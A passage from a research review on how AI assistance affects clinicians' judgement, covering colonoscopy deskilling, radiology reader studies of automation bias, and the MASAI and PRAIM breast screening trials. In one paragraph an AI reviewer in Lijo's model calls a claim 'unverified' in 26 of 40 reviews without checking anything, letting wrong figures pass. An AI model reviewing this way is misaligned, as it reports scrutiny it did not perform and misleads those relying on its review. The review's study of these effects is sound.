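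There are several reasons to doubt that the AI caused the fall. The detection rate can drop because fewer patients have adenomas, not only because doctors miss more of them, and nobody knows how many of these patients had any. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, and the centres filled the free slots from their waiting lists. They performed 1,382 colonoscopies in the second period, compared with 795 in the first. The mix of patients may have changed in ways the adjustment missed, and busier doctors may have looked less carefully. Budzyń and colleagues had no data on how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel, which would have helped to show whether they searched for less time or searched less well.

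The fall was largest at the centres that had started with the highest rates, as would happen if those rates had been high partly by luck. The rate for the five female endoscopists fell from 37.5% to 22.4% and the rate for the 14 male endoscopists from 25.2% to 22.4%, so about two thirds of the drop came from the five women. The number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, found per colonoscopy stayed the same.

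In an interview carried by The Hospitalist soon after publication, Budzyń and Romańczyk said the drop "points to a genuine change in behavior". Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), warned against concluding that AI alone was responsible. By December, Budzyń and Romańczyk were calling their work hypothesis-generating in a reply to letters in the journal. In one of those letters, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) argue that doctors may have redirected their attention to other parts of the job, such as exposing the whole bowel lining. They consider this unsafe only if hospitals let doctors lose the skills they need to work without AI. The study can't show whether doctors redirected their attention, because it measured detection and not what they did with the attention they saved.

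The main follow-up so far, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), found no loss of skill. It followed 13 Norwegian endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again, and measured how often they found a polyp of at least 5 mm.

| Endoscopists | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
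|---|---|---|---|
| 7 inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Only the inexperienced group's rise with AI was statistically significant. Both groups spent longer inspecting the bowel with the AI on, so the software doesn't seem to have shortened their searches.

This weakens the case for lasting harm, but it doesn't directly contradict the Polish result. Pedersen and colleagues point out that they tested doctors after removing the AI, whereas the Polish doctors were still using it on other days, so a bad habit could disappear once doctors stop using the tool. The Norwegian study also would not detect a loss confined to polyps under 5 mm, and its confidence interval for experienced doctors is compatible with a fall from 28% to about 23%. The inexperienced doctors gained well over a year of practice between the first phase and the last, which could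 have hidden a small loss.

A Japanese study is closer to the Polish design. *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025) followed a centre that had put AI in half its endoscopy rooms, so doctors kept working both with and without it. Over three years and 4,712 matched colonoscopies, detection without the AI did not decline, and doctors who started with high detection rates continued to improve. That counts against the idea that alternating with an AI always makes people worse when they work without it. However, the study wasn't randomised, three years of experience may have masked some harm, and the editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* notes that developers of the AI system were on the research team.

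One study showed a fall and two showed none, so a large, lasting loss of skill among experienced endoscopists looks unlikely, though a temporary one remains possible. A separate problem is that people who learn with the AI from the start may never learn to work without it. *Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Colonoscopy Improves Adenoma Detection by Trainee and Less-Experienced Endoscopists*, a meta-analysis of five randomised trials, found that AI helped these doctors while they were using it and identified their later performance without it as the priority question for research.

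### Comparing remedies

**Judging before seeing the AI's output** has the clearest rationale, since the AI's flags can't influence a search that is already over. But merely expecting AI support may worsen the first search, as it did for doctors in a mammography experiment cited by Budzyń and colleagues. Wrong advice can also change a correct first judgement, as happened to some clinicians diagnosing hoarse voices in the study by Hou and colleagues. And the reviewer still has to do the whole search, which removes much of the time saving.

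**Citations that can be checked** should help by making flaws quicker to find. In Lijo's model, when 30% of drafts are flawed, cutting κ from five minutes to one reduces the best checking time from 17.8 minutes to 5.2 and escaped flaws from 0.85% of drafts to 0.17%. This is the only remedy here expected to make review both faster and better, but Lijo did not test the prediction. AI helps doctors find polyps, where they can inspect the marked spot, but in a trial with 50 physicians, access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve diagnostic reasoning (the median score was 76% with it and 74% without). Sánchez hypothesizes that ease of checking may explain the difference. But citations don't help reviewers notice what a draft leaves out.

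Warnings have worked poorly so far. Lijo repeated the 3% condition but told the AI reviewer to treat claims about the drafter's track record as unverified. In 26 of 40 reviews, it called the 3% figure unverified but checked nothing, and seven wrong figures got through, compared with nine without the instruction. Training may not be enough for people either. Sánchez describes a trial of 44 physicians who had all completed a 20-hour course in AI literacy. Those given deliberately wrong suggestions still reasoned less accurately. The trial had no untrained group, so it can't show whether the course reduced the harm. More encouragingly, Kunar and Watson (2023) reported that presenting a detection aid as fallible helped people find cancers. Giving reviewers a measured error rate for their own kind of material might work better than a general warning. Lijo's AI reviewer checked everything when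 given the true rate of 30%, though people may not respond the same way.

**Displayed uncertainty** has the weakest support of the four. Sánchez and van de Sande and colleagues both recommend it, but neither cites a test showing that it helps reviewers catch AI errors. Showing uncertainty only on flags can help a reviewer reject a bad flag, but it can't help with flaws the AI didn't flag. For those, the tool would have to show uncertainty about the material it passed, and even then a flaw missed with high confidence would look safe. Sánchez warns that explanations can also raise trust without helping clinicians tell right output from wrong, and in Benk and Miller's word puzzles, explanations lowered people's threshold further than a bare recommendation did.

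## Radiology experiments in which readers work with and without AI

A good way to find out how an AI changes people's judgments is to have the same people judge the same material with and without it. Radiology suits this well because hospitals keep scans from patients whose diagnosis later became clear, and radiologists can reread them without affecting anyone's care. The usual design is the multi-reader, multi-case study. In one such study, *Impact of artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening with mammography* (Dang, Chazard and colleagues, 2022), twelve radiologists read 314 mammograms with and without AI, in two sessions four weeks apart. Each radiologist's unassisted reading is the baseline for the assisted one, so both conditions include the same weak readers and difficult scans.

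In *Deep Learning for Chest X-ray Diagnosis*, 111 radiologists read 50 X-rays without AI and then a different 50 with it. Their average score rose from 597 to 619, and their time fell from 3,279 seconds to 1,926. But the second 50 X-rays may have been easier, and the radiologists had already practised on the first 50.

In a paired experiment, a radiologist may remember a scan, or what the AI marked on it, from an earlier session. Researchers leave weeks between sessions, called the washout, to let that memory fade. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) tested whether this works. Some of its radiologists saw each patient's chest X-ray four times, at least two weeks apart. Their estimates moved towards the AI's when its output was on the screen, but not when they had seen that output only in an earlier session. So two weeks seems to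 be enough for chest X-rays. However, the radiologists got faster as they became familiar with the software, which suggests that some of the time saved in the 111-radiologist test came from practice.

The statistics have to allow for two kinds of luck. Ten radiologists who each read 14 cancers produce 140 readings, but these are far from 140 independent pieces of evidence. If three of the 14 cancers happen to be ones on which the AI is unusually misleading, all ten radiologists will suffer. The standard error (SE) of the average change, which is the typical size of its chance error, is given by

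SE² = v²/R + w²/C + e²/(R × C)

R is the number of readers and C the number of cases. The AI's effect varies between readers with standard deviation v and between cases with standard deviation w, and e is the standard deviation of the remaining variation. Suppose v is 10 percentage points, w is 20 and e is 40. With ten readers and 14 cancer cases, the standard error is 7.1 points. Someone who treated the 140 readings as independent would calculate 3.9 and be much too confident. Even a thousand readers would only reduce the standard error to 5.4, because there would still be only 14 cases. Agarwal and colleagues account for variation between both readers and cases by clustering standard errors by radiologist and by patient, but many smaller studies don't account for both.

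### Test sets full of cancer

If 0.6% of screened women have cancer and the AI misses three cancers in ten, a radiologist would have to read nearly 7,800 ordinary screening mammograms to see 14 cancers that the AI missed. Radiologists in a reader study can't be expected to read that many twice, once with AI and once without, so researchers add cancers to the test set, often until they make up half of it. This makes a small study possible but changes how radiologists read.

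*Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* (Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand, 2024) measured how much radiologists' verdicts differ between ordinary screening and the laboratory. The study used archived mammograms from a Swedish hospital, of 379 women with cancer and 379 without, and the verdicts the hospital's radiologists had given in ordinary screening. Three other radiologists then read all 758 women's mammograms in the laboratory, first without AI and six weeks later with it. As in Swedish screening, two people read each mammogram, and a discussion determined which women to recall for further tests.

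| | Women with cancer recalled | Healthy women recalled |
|---|---|---|
| Original screening, no AI | 61% | 2% |
| Test set, no AI | 81% | 33% |
| Test set, with AI | 75% | 14% |
| AI alone (flagged) | 69% | 4% |

Nobody told the study radiologists how common cancer was in the set. Al-Bazzaz and colleagues think the radiologists gradually realised that there was a lot of it and became readier to recall women. That is surely part of the explanation, but a lower threshold alone doesn't explain why their d′ was only 1.3, when the original screening results give about 2.4. At a d′ of 2.4, radiologists who recalled 33% of healthy women, as these did, should have caught about 98% of the cancers, but these caught 81%. They were different people from the original radiologists, and their task was harder because they couldn't see the women's earlier mammograms or reported symptoms, which the original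 radiologists could.

With the AI, the radiologists' balance of misses and false alarms moved towards the AI's own, which its makers' score and an earlier calibration had matched to ordinary screening. They missed 39 cancers that they had caught without it and caught 16 that they had missed, a net loss of 23. After seeing the AI's output, the two readers on each case dropped 168 suspicions, 57 of which were cancers, and added six. Despite the missed cancers, d′ rose to about 1.75 because the AI removed so many false alarms. Reading also took 38% less time.

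This AI lowered radiologists' catch rate by six points in a test set where they were recalling a third of healthy women. In real screening, their catch rate without AI was 61%, so a shift towards the AI's 69% might well have raised it. An enriched test set can therefore show an effect in the wrong direction, which is a good reason to run randomised trials in screening programmes.

### Wrong advice from a simulated AI

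In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. The radiologists saw a suggested category for each mammogram, which they believed came from a new AI product. There was no AI, and the researchers had chosen the suggestions. They made the first ten correct to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 wrong.

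| Radiologists | Correct when the advice was right | Correct when the advice was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 11 inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| 11 moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| 5 very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

According to the Radiological Society of North America's press release *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), the very experienced radiologists, who averaged more than 15 years in the job, still misjudged more than half of the cases in which the AI gave wrong advice. Inexperienced radiologists were more likely than the others to follow the AI when it suggested a category that was too high.

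These gaps are very large, but they don't show how much right advice helped or wrong advice hurt, because they compare the two with each other rather than with no advice. Suppose inexperienced radiologists working alone would have got 60% of these mammograms right. Right advice would then have added 20 points and wrong advice taken away 40. If they would have got only 40% right alone, right advice would have added 40 points and wrong advice taken away 20. The score also differs from a catch rate, because it counts errors that wouldn't lead to a missed cancer. For example, choosing category 4 instead of 5 is an error, but both categories normally lead to a biopsy.

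The advice was wrong in 30% of the main set, a far higher error rate than a hospital would accept in a product it kept using. If an AI gave wrong advice on 5% of cases and inexperienced radiologists reacted in the same way, they would be right about 77% of the time overall. But they might react differently, because people who rarely see an AI make mistakes have less reason to be suspicious of it. The experiment is strong evidence that wrong advice can mislead radiologists, but it doesn't reliably measure how often this happens in practice.

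### False aneurysms

*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms* (Kim, Schramm and colleagues, 2025) describes a German experiment in which nine radiologists searched 20 brain scans for aneurysms, which are bulges in an artery that can burst. The AI was a real product, and its mistakes were real. On ten of the scans, it had marked at least one harmless feature, such as a looping vessel, as an aneurysm. In each session the radiologists read one part of the set with AI and the other without, and about six weeks later they swapped. This is better than having everyone use the AI second, because practice helps the readings without AI as well as those with it.

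The false marks affected the least experienced readers most. Without AI, the three residents were certain in 19 of 30 readings that there was no aneurysm at the spot in question. With the false mark on the screen, they were certain in only seven, and they recommended a follow-up MRI 21 times instead of nine. Three board-certified radiologists went from 18 certain readings to 14, a drop that could be due to chance, and three specialist neuroradiologists stayed at 19.

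On average, radiologists found 97% of the aneurysms with the AI and 88% without it. With the AI, they wrongly reported aneurysms no more often and took 136 seconds per scan instead of 179. The residents improved the most, from finding 69% of the aneurysms to 100%. But the study included only scans on which the AI had marked something, so it could hardly have detected the form of automation bias in which radiologists overlook aneurysms the AI hasn't marked. Several of the radiologists said they weren't worried about aneurysms the AI might miss, because they assumed the manufacturer had tuned it to miss very few.

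Two of the radiologists said they would feel obliged to follow up an AI finding for legal reasons even if they doubted it. Recommending follow-up for that reason would count as following wrong advice, even if the radiologist had recognized the error. Asking radiologists what they believe separately from what they recommend, as this study did, helps distinguish these cases from ones where the radiologist missed the error.

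The p-values deserve some caution because Kim, Schramm and colleagues planned their sample size as a number of readings, and the 360 readings came from nine people and 20 scans.

### Do some radiologists gain more than others?

Both of these experiments suggest that experience protects people from bad advice. Two larger analyses, which used an older chest X-ray model, complicate that conclusion. In one, first circulated in 2023, Agarwal and colleagues compared 227 radiologists with the pooled judgement of five chest specialists. The AI alone was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists, yet showing the radiologists its estimates did not improve their average accuracy, while showing them the patient's clinical history did.

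The radiologists' estimates moved 18% closer to the AI's, so they weren't ignoring it. They improved when the AI was confident and got worse when it was unsure. According to Agarwal and colleagues, the best explanation is that radiologists gave the AI's estimate too little weight and wrongly treated it as independent of their own reading, even though both came from the same X-ray.

These mistakes need not cancel out. Suppose one patient in ten has a certain condition, so the odds are 1 to 9. The radiologist sees a shadow that is nine times as common in patients with the condition as in those without it, which brings the odds to even, or 50%. The AI also flags the X-ray as suspicious. If the flag is based on the same shadow, it adds no information and the probability is still 50%. A radiologist who treats the flag as independent evidence of equal strength arrives at odds of 9 to 1, or 90%.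 One who treats it as independent evidence but gives it too little weight, say a factor of three, still arrives at 75%.

This would also explain how radiologists can underuse an AI on average and still accept some of its errors. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that, unless training can correct these mistakes, most cases should go either to the radiologist alone or to the AI alone. That conclusion depends on how good the AI is and how it presents its output, so it may not hold for current products.

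In *Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists*, Yu, Moehring and colleagues (2024) studied 140 radiologists, each of whom had read 60 cases from a pool of 324. The AI helped some and harmed others. Neither years of experience, specialising in chest imaging, having used AI before nor being a weak reader without AI predicted who would benefit.

Yu and colleagues found a strong link between poor unassisted reading and benefit from AI when they measured both on the same cases, but the link was not significant when they measured skill on one set of cases and benefit on another. Using the same cases for both can exaggerate the link, because a radiologist who does badly on some unassisted cases by bad luck will probably do better on them next time, with or without AI. Any claim that AI helps the weakest reviewers most therefore needs to be checked by measuring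 skill and benefit on separate cases.

Yu and colleagues' results don't necessarily contradict the smaller experiments. They measured the net effect of an AI that was mostly right. An experienced radiologist might resist its bad advice but also gain less from its good advice, and these effects could cancel out. The samples also differ, because the residents in the aneurysm study had less than a year in neuroradiology, while the median radiologist in the larger study had six years of experience.

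The size of the AI's error did predict the effect. Radiologists' error fell by 0.7 points on average when the AI's probability was within 20 points of the specialists', and rose by 16.8 points when it was more than 80 points off. Overestimates did more harm than underestimates of the same size, and moderate underestimates even left radiologists closer to the specialists than they had been without AI. This is a little surprising if people tend to overlook disease that an AI fails to flag, although giving 30% where the specialists say 60% is different from leaving a cancer unmarked on a mammogram. Yu and colleagues warn against inferring a mechanism from the pattern.

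### The newest reader studies

On average, readers have mostly continued to perform better with AI. In *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search*, 12 breast radiologists read mammograms with and without AI while a camera tracked their eyes. RSNA (2025) reported that they detected cancer more accurately with the AI and focused more of their attention on suspicious areas. This is the desired result when the AI marks the right area.

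Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026), in *Automation bias in action*, deliberately used mammograms that the AI had often misread. Of the 60 mammograms, 40 were of cancers, and the AI had missed 14 of these. It had raised false alarms on another 14 mammograms. Ten British readers' median sensitivity on the cancers the AI had missed fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it.

Among healthy women whose mammograms the AI falsely marked, readers correctly cleared 39% with the AI and only 21% without it. The result is surprising because false marks would seem likely to increase recalls. *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* (Hall, 2026) reports that the radiologist Paola Clauser attributed it to experienced readers' good judgement. She may be right, but the software showed a mark for any suspicion score of 10 or more out of 100, so a low score next to a mark could also have reassured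 readers.

Readers may also have become more reluctant to recall anyone. All ten read without AI first and with AI six weeks later, so anything else that changed between the sessions would look like an effect of the AI. In a signal detection model, a threshold shift large enough to produce the improvement on healthy women would by itself lower sensitivity from 71% to about 51%, accounting for about 20 points of the 32-point drop. This calculation is rough because it uses medians and different sets of mammograms, and the AI may itself have caused the shift. Having half the readers start with the AI would have helped show whether it did.

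The eye-tracking data are also inconclusive. On the cancers that the AI missed, readers made 0.44 fixations (pauses of the eye) per second with the AI and 0.47 without. The difference is statistically significant, but it seems small given that detections fell by nearly half. Readers may have looked at many of these cancers and dismissed them.

Readers sometimes defer less to an AI than to a colleague. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, when the first opinion was wrong, the second reader's odds of reaching the correct decision were about twice as high if that opinion came from an AI rather than a human. Final accuracy was still lower with the AI as first reader (80.8%, against 85.0% with a human) because the AI raised more false alarms.

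After the 2023 experiment, Dratsch suggested showing radiologists how confident the AI is. Researchers presented a test of this idea at RSNA's conference, which ended on 3 December 2026. Their system puts each mammogram in one of three zones. In two of them it treats the AI's positive or negative verdict as reliable, and in the third it advises radiologists to rely on their own judgement. Hall (2026), in *Can an Emerging AI Framework Reduce Potential Automation Bias*, gives mean sensitivities of 95% with the zones, 73.3% with standard AI and 61.7% without AI. (The summary above the article says 93% instead of 95%.)

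A gain of more than 20 points over standard AI would be remarkable, and it is the strongest support so far for displaying uncertainty. But a third of the mammograms that unassisted radiologists cleared contained cancer, so cancer must have been very common in the test set. Specificity and the area under the ROC curve did not differ significantly between the three conditions. Combined with such a large jump in sensitivity, this suggests either that the study was small or that radiologists mainly became more willing to recall patients. Manisha Bahl, one of the researchers, called for larger reader studies. Hall's article doesn't report how many cancers radiologists caught among those the system had wrongly put in the reliable negative zone, which would be the most important result for safety.

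In all of these experiments, the AI gave radiologists marks, scores or categories. AI can also draft the written report for a radiologist to correct, and these results may not apply to that task. Yu and colleagues suggest that a detailed report could help radiologists recognise when the AI is wrong, because it gives them more to check than a probability alone. Sánchez, however, worries that fluent language conveys more confidence than the output deserves. A 2024 study described in RSNA's *Incorrect AI Advice Influences Diagnostic Decisions* gives this concern some support, since physicians tended to rely too much on AI that pointed to a specific area of an X-ray. A reader study of drafted reports would have to count false statements and omitted findings separately, as with legal drafts, because omissions are harder to spot.

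### Which studies separate out what the AI missed

| Study | Radiologists | Result for disease that the AI missed |
|---|---|---|
| Taib and colleagues | 10 | Separate catch rates: 71% without AI, 39% with it |
| Al-Bazzaz and colleagues | 3 | None, only the average for all cancers |
| Kim, Schramm and colleagues | 9 | None, only the average for all aneurysms |
| Dratsch and colleagues | 27 | None, but separate accuracy for right and wrong advice |
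| Agarwal and colleagues | 227 | None, but separate effects by the AI's confidence |
| Yu and colleagues | 140 | None, but separate effects by the size and direction of the AI's error |
| Hall, on the uncertainty zones | not given | None, only averages |

An average detection rate doesn't show how often readers catch the cancers that AI misses. In the Swedish study, the AI flagged 261 of the 379 cancers and missed 118, and radiologists using it recalled 284. They found just 23 of the 118 (19%) if they recalled every cancer it flagged, but they could have found all 118 if they dismissed many of its correct flags. The published totals are consistent with both possibilities, though the 57 cancers among the dropped suspicions make the second hard to believe. Of the studies in the table, only the one by Taib and colleagues directly measured how often readers caught cancers the AI missed, and it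 did so with 14 cancers.

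## Breast screening trials that count the cancers missed

Reader studies have raised false hopes about mammography software before. In 1998 the FDA approved computer-aided detection (CAD), older software that marks suspicious spots on a mammogram for the radiologist to check. US public health insurance was paying for it by 2002, and by 2008 radiologists used it on 74% of mammograms, according to *Artificial Intelligence Applications in Breast Imaging*.

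*Comparison of standard and double reading and computer-aided detection (CAD)* reports an early experiment in which 19 radiologists read mammograms from 120 women, 31 of whom had a cancer that ordinary screening had missed. With CAD, the radiologists identified 42% of those cancers instead of 32%, but they also recalled 24% of the women without cancer instead of 17%. Their d′, a measure of how well they distinguished women with cancer from women without it, was 0.50 without CAD and 0.51 with it, so nearly all of the gain came from recalling women more readily.

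Fenton, Taplin and colleagues (2007) studied CAD in ordinary practice, using records of 429,345 mammograms from 43 US facilities. According to Contemporary OB/GYN's *Computer-aided detection reduces mammogram accuracy*, specificity fell from 90.2% to 87.2% at the seven facilities that used CAD, and biopsies rose by 19.7%, while the cancer detection rate stayed the same. That is about 30 more false alarms for every 1,000 women without cancer. A later analysis of 1.6 million mammograms, summarised by NEJM Clinician, found a much smaller fall in specificity, from 91.9% to 91.4%, and no change in sensitivity.

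In 2015, researchers used records from the Breast Cancer Surveillance Consortium, a US network of screening registries, to compare 495,818 digital mammograms read with computer-aided detection (CAD) with 129,807 read without it. The mammograms were read by 271 radiologists at 66 facilities, and the researchers used tumour registries to identify the cancers they had missed. Sensitivity was 85.3% with CAD and 87.3% without, a difference that could be due to chance. Among radiologists who read some mammograms with CAD and others without, sensitivity was significantly lower with CAD.

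These field studies did not assign CAD at random, but none found a visible benefit from it. One likely reason is the number of false marks. In the experiment with 19 radiologists, CAD made an average of 2.8 marks per woman. At that rate, a radiologist who screens 1,000 women sees about 2,800 marks and perhaps six cancers, and soon learns that a mark is weak evidence of cancer.

CAD did better in *Single reading with computer-aided detection for screening mammography* (2008), a randomised British trial of 31,057 women. One radiologist with CAD found about as many cancers as two without it. However, the trial compared only the cancers that screening found, which is not enough to show what each method missed.

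### What interval cancers add

Suppose 10,000 women have 50 dangerous cancers and 20 that grow too slowly ever to cause harm. Two radiologists find 40 of the dangerous cancers and 10 of the slow ones, or 50 in all. One radiologist with an AI finds 37 of the dangerous cancers and 18 of the slow ones, or 55 in all. The radiologist with the AI detects 10% more cancers but misses three more of the dangerous ones.

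Many cancers missed at screening are found later, when a woman notices a symptom. Doctors call cancers diagnosed between a clear screen and the next one interval cancers. In the example, missed tumours would lead to up to 13 interval cancers in the AI group and up to 10 in the other group, and both groups would have some from tumours that appeared after the screen. Interval cancers make up about 30% of cancers in screened women, according to *AI-based selection of individuals for supplemental MRI in population-based breast cancer screening*, and they tend to be more aggressive than cancers found at screening.

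Counting interval cancers takes years, and many of them don't result from a radiologist's mistake. For *Missed and true interval cancers on digital breast tomosynthesis screening mammograms*, radiologists reviewed the screening images of 46 interval cancers. They judged that 17% had clearly been missed, another 22% had shown small but significant signs, and 41% had shown nothing. This was a small review of 3D mammograms, but it suggests that the number of interval cancers is an insensitive measure of how well radiologists search. If 40% of interval cancers could have been caught at screening and radiologists begin to miss 50% more of that kind, the total rises by only 20%.

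Interval cancers also count as the misses when calculating sensitivity, which is the number of cancers found at screening divided by the total of screen-detected and interval cancers. Slow-growing cancers inflate this figure because they count as catches when screening finds them but never become interval cancers when screening misses them. In the example, the AI group finds 74% of the dangerous cancers and the other group finds 80%. If every missed dangerous cancer is diagnosed before the next screen, the calculated sensitivities are 81% and 83%, a gap less than half the size of the real one.

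The length of follow-up affects measured sensitivity too. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* followed British women for 39 months, long enough to include their next routine screen, and put the first reader's sensitivity at only 44%. That figure can't be compared with one based on two years of follow-up.

### How MASAI worked

The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence trial (MASAI) was the first randomised trial of modern AI in breast screening to report interval cancers. *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) describes the design. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the imaging system at four Swedish sites randomly assigned 105,934 women, after their mammograms, to AI-supported screening or to standard reading by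 two radiologists. Only 172 women opted out.

The AI, a commercial product called Transpara, scored each mammogram in the first group from 1 to 10. One radiologist read each mammogram that scored 1 to 9, and two read each one that scored 10. The radiologists could see the score from the start. For scores of 8 and above, the AI also marked suspicious areas, but the radiologists were told to read the images themselves before looking at the marks. They were also told to recall any woman in roughly the top 1% of scores unless the finding was obviously a false alarm.

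The sixteen radiologists who took part rolled a die before each session to decide which group's mammograms to read. This kept them from choosing the cases they preferred, but they always knew which group they were reading.

| | AI-supported | Two radiologists, no AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Women recalled | 1,110 | 1,027 |
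| Recalled women without cancer | 772 | 765 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The figures on missed cancers come from the final results, which Gommers, Hernström and colleagues published in January 2026 as *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*.

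The AI group needed 44% fewer readings. Radiologists probably saved less than 44% of their time, because most of the skipped readings were second readings of low-scoring mammograms, which tend to be quick.

Sensitivity was significantly higher in the AI group, and the number of false alarms was almost the same. But the AI group had 76 more cancers found at screening and only 11 fewer interval cancers, so it had 65 more cancers in total. Random assignment should have given both groups about the same number. Chance may account for some of the difference. Some of the additional cancers may be ones that two radiologists would have found at the next screen, in which case the AI group benefited from an earlier diagnosis. The rest may be cancers that would never have caused harm.

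The types of cancer give mixed evidence on this. Most of the extra cancers were small invasive tumours that had not reached the lymph nodes. Of the 53 extra invasive cancers, 33 were grade I, the least aggressive grade. But the AI group had no more low-grade ductal carcinoma in situ than the control group, and doctors particularly worry about treating this early form of cancer unnecessarily. The next round of screening should help answer the question, because early diagnosis in one round ought to leave fewer cancers to find in the next. Sánchez notes that none of MASAI's analyses measured overdiagnosis or deaths from breast cancer.

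The results also come from one country, one make of mammography machine and one version of the AI. A newer version was available by the time they appeared. In a Norwegian comparison, *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*, the newer version gave a score of 10 to 93.5% of the cancers found at screening, while the older version, which MASAI used, gave that score to 87.1%. The two versions hardly differed on interval cancers (44.5% and 45.0%).

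American radiologists have another reason for caution, since usually only one of them reads each mammogram. In *Leading Breast Radiologists Discuss the Recent Lancet Study on AI* (Hall, 2026), breast radiologist Amy Patel questions whether the results apply to American practice. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* reports that the Korean AI-STREAM study did test AI with a single reader, and found 5.70 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.01 without AI. These detection rates don't show what the readers missed.

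### The 20% margin

MASAI mainly tested whether AI-supported screening led to more interval cancers. No trial can prove that two rates are identical, so the researchers set a non-inferiority margin of 20%. They would accept AI-supported screening if the data ruled out an interval cancer rate more than 20% above the rate under standard screening. With a standard rate of 1.76 per 1,000, that allows up to about 35 extra interval cancers per 100,000 women.

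The AI group's interval cancer rate was 0.88 times the standard group's (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). The upper end is below 1.20, so the AI arrangement passed. Based on the figures in The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening*, that range runs from 70 fewer interval cancers per 100,000 women to 28 more.

Because the confidence interval also includes 1, the trial did not establish that AI reduces interval cancers. Gommers and colleagues acknowledge that it "was not powered to show superiority" (quoted in Hall, 2026, *Large Mammography Study Suggests Adjunctive AI May Have an Impact*). Lund University's press release, *AI support in breast cancer screening*, nevertheless has "Fewer missed cancer cases" in its headline. The trial did count fewer interval cancers with AI, 82 against 93, but the difference could easily be due to chance.

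The AI arrangement passed narrowly. By the usual calculation, 84 interval cancers in the AI group instead of 82 would have raised the upper end of the confidence interval to 1.21. With 93 in each group, the upper end would have been about 1.33, and the trial would have failed to show non-inferiority even though the groups had done equally well. A trial of 106,000 women was therefore too small to show that two equally good arrangements are within 20% of each other, and the AI group needed somewhat fewer interval cancers than the other group to pass.

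The margin is also less strict than it sounds for cancers that a radiologist could have caught. If about 40% of interval cancers are catchable, as the small review of 3D mammograms suggests, then about 37 of the 93 in the standard group were. The trial's upper limit allows for about 17 more interval cancers in the AI group. If all 17 were catchable, radiologists in the AI group would have missed nearly 50% more catchable cancers than those in the standard group. The best estimate is that they missed fewer, but the trial can't exclude this worst case.

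### PRAIM and the radiologists who chose

*Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) reports on the German PRAIM study, which followed 461,818 women at 12 sites, more than four times as many women as in MASAI. The 119 radiologists decided for each mammogram whether to open it in software with AI support. A woman counted in the AI group if at least one of her two readers did so.

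The AI tagged 57% of mammograms as normal and rated about 1.5% as highly suspicious. If a radiologist judged one of these suspicious mammograms to be clear, a "safety net" alert marked the suspicious area so the radiologist could reconsider.

After adjustment, screening found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 5.7 in the control group, a 17.6% higher rate with AI (95% confidence interval 5.7% to 30.8%). Recall rates were similar. The margin here was 10%, but it applied to the detection rate because the researchers didn't yet have data on interval cancers.

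The adjustment more than doubled the gap between the groups, whose raw rates were 6.4 and 6.0. During the study, the researchers learned that some radiologists used the AI software to read the mammograms it had tagged as normal, then switched to their old software for the rest. The old software had useful features, such as zooming in on all four images at once, and made it easier to discuss difficult cases with colleagues. The switching left the control group with a disproportionate number of suspicious mammograms. Eisemann and colleagues call this "severe selection bias" and had to change their analysis plan.

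The researchers' new method gave most weight to mammograms that could plausibly have ended up in either group, based on who the readers were and whether the AI had tagged the case as normal. When they tested an imaginary treatment that should have had no effect, they found a difference of only 0.8%, which is reassuring. But the method can't correct for unrecorded reasons why a mammogram ended up in one group. For example, a radiologist might have chosen the software based on how difficult the image looked, and two mammograms that the AI didn't tag as normal can differ greatly in difficulty. The known bias worked against the AI, so the true effect may be as large as reported, or larger. MASAI assigned participants at random, so its results don't depend on guesses about this kind of bias.

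Ductal carcinoma in situ accounted for 0.6 of the one extra cancer found per 1,000. The increase in invasive cancers, from 4.8 to 5.2 per 1,000, could be due to chance. Eisemann and colleagues say that the 204 cancers found after safety-net alerts would otherwise have been missed. That is probably too strong, because a second radiologist also read every mammogram and might have caught some of them. Follow-up over two to three years should show whether the extra detection led to fewer interval cancers.

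### Cancers that the AI scored as low risk

Neither study set out to test whether radiologists still find the cancers that the AI misses. MASAI changed two things at once for mammograms with low scores. One radiologist read them instead of two, and that radiologist knew the score was low. Hernström and colleagues wanted the score to influence the reading, and they describe this influence as a "beneficial bias" that should make radiologists raise fewer false alarms on low-risk mammograms and miss fewer cancers on high-risk ones. One would expect the same bias to make them miss more cancers on low-risk mammograms.

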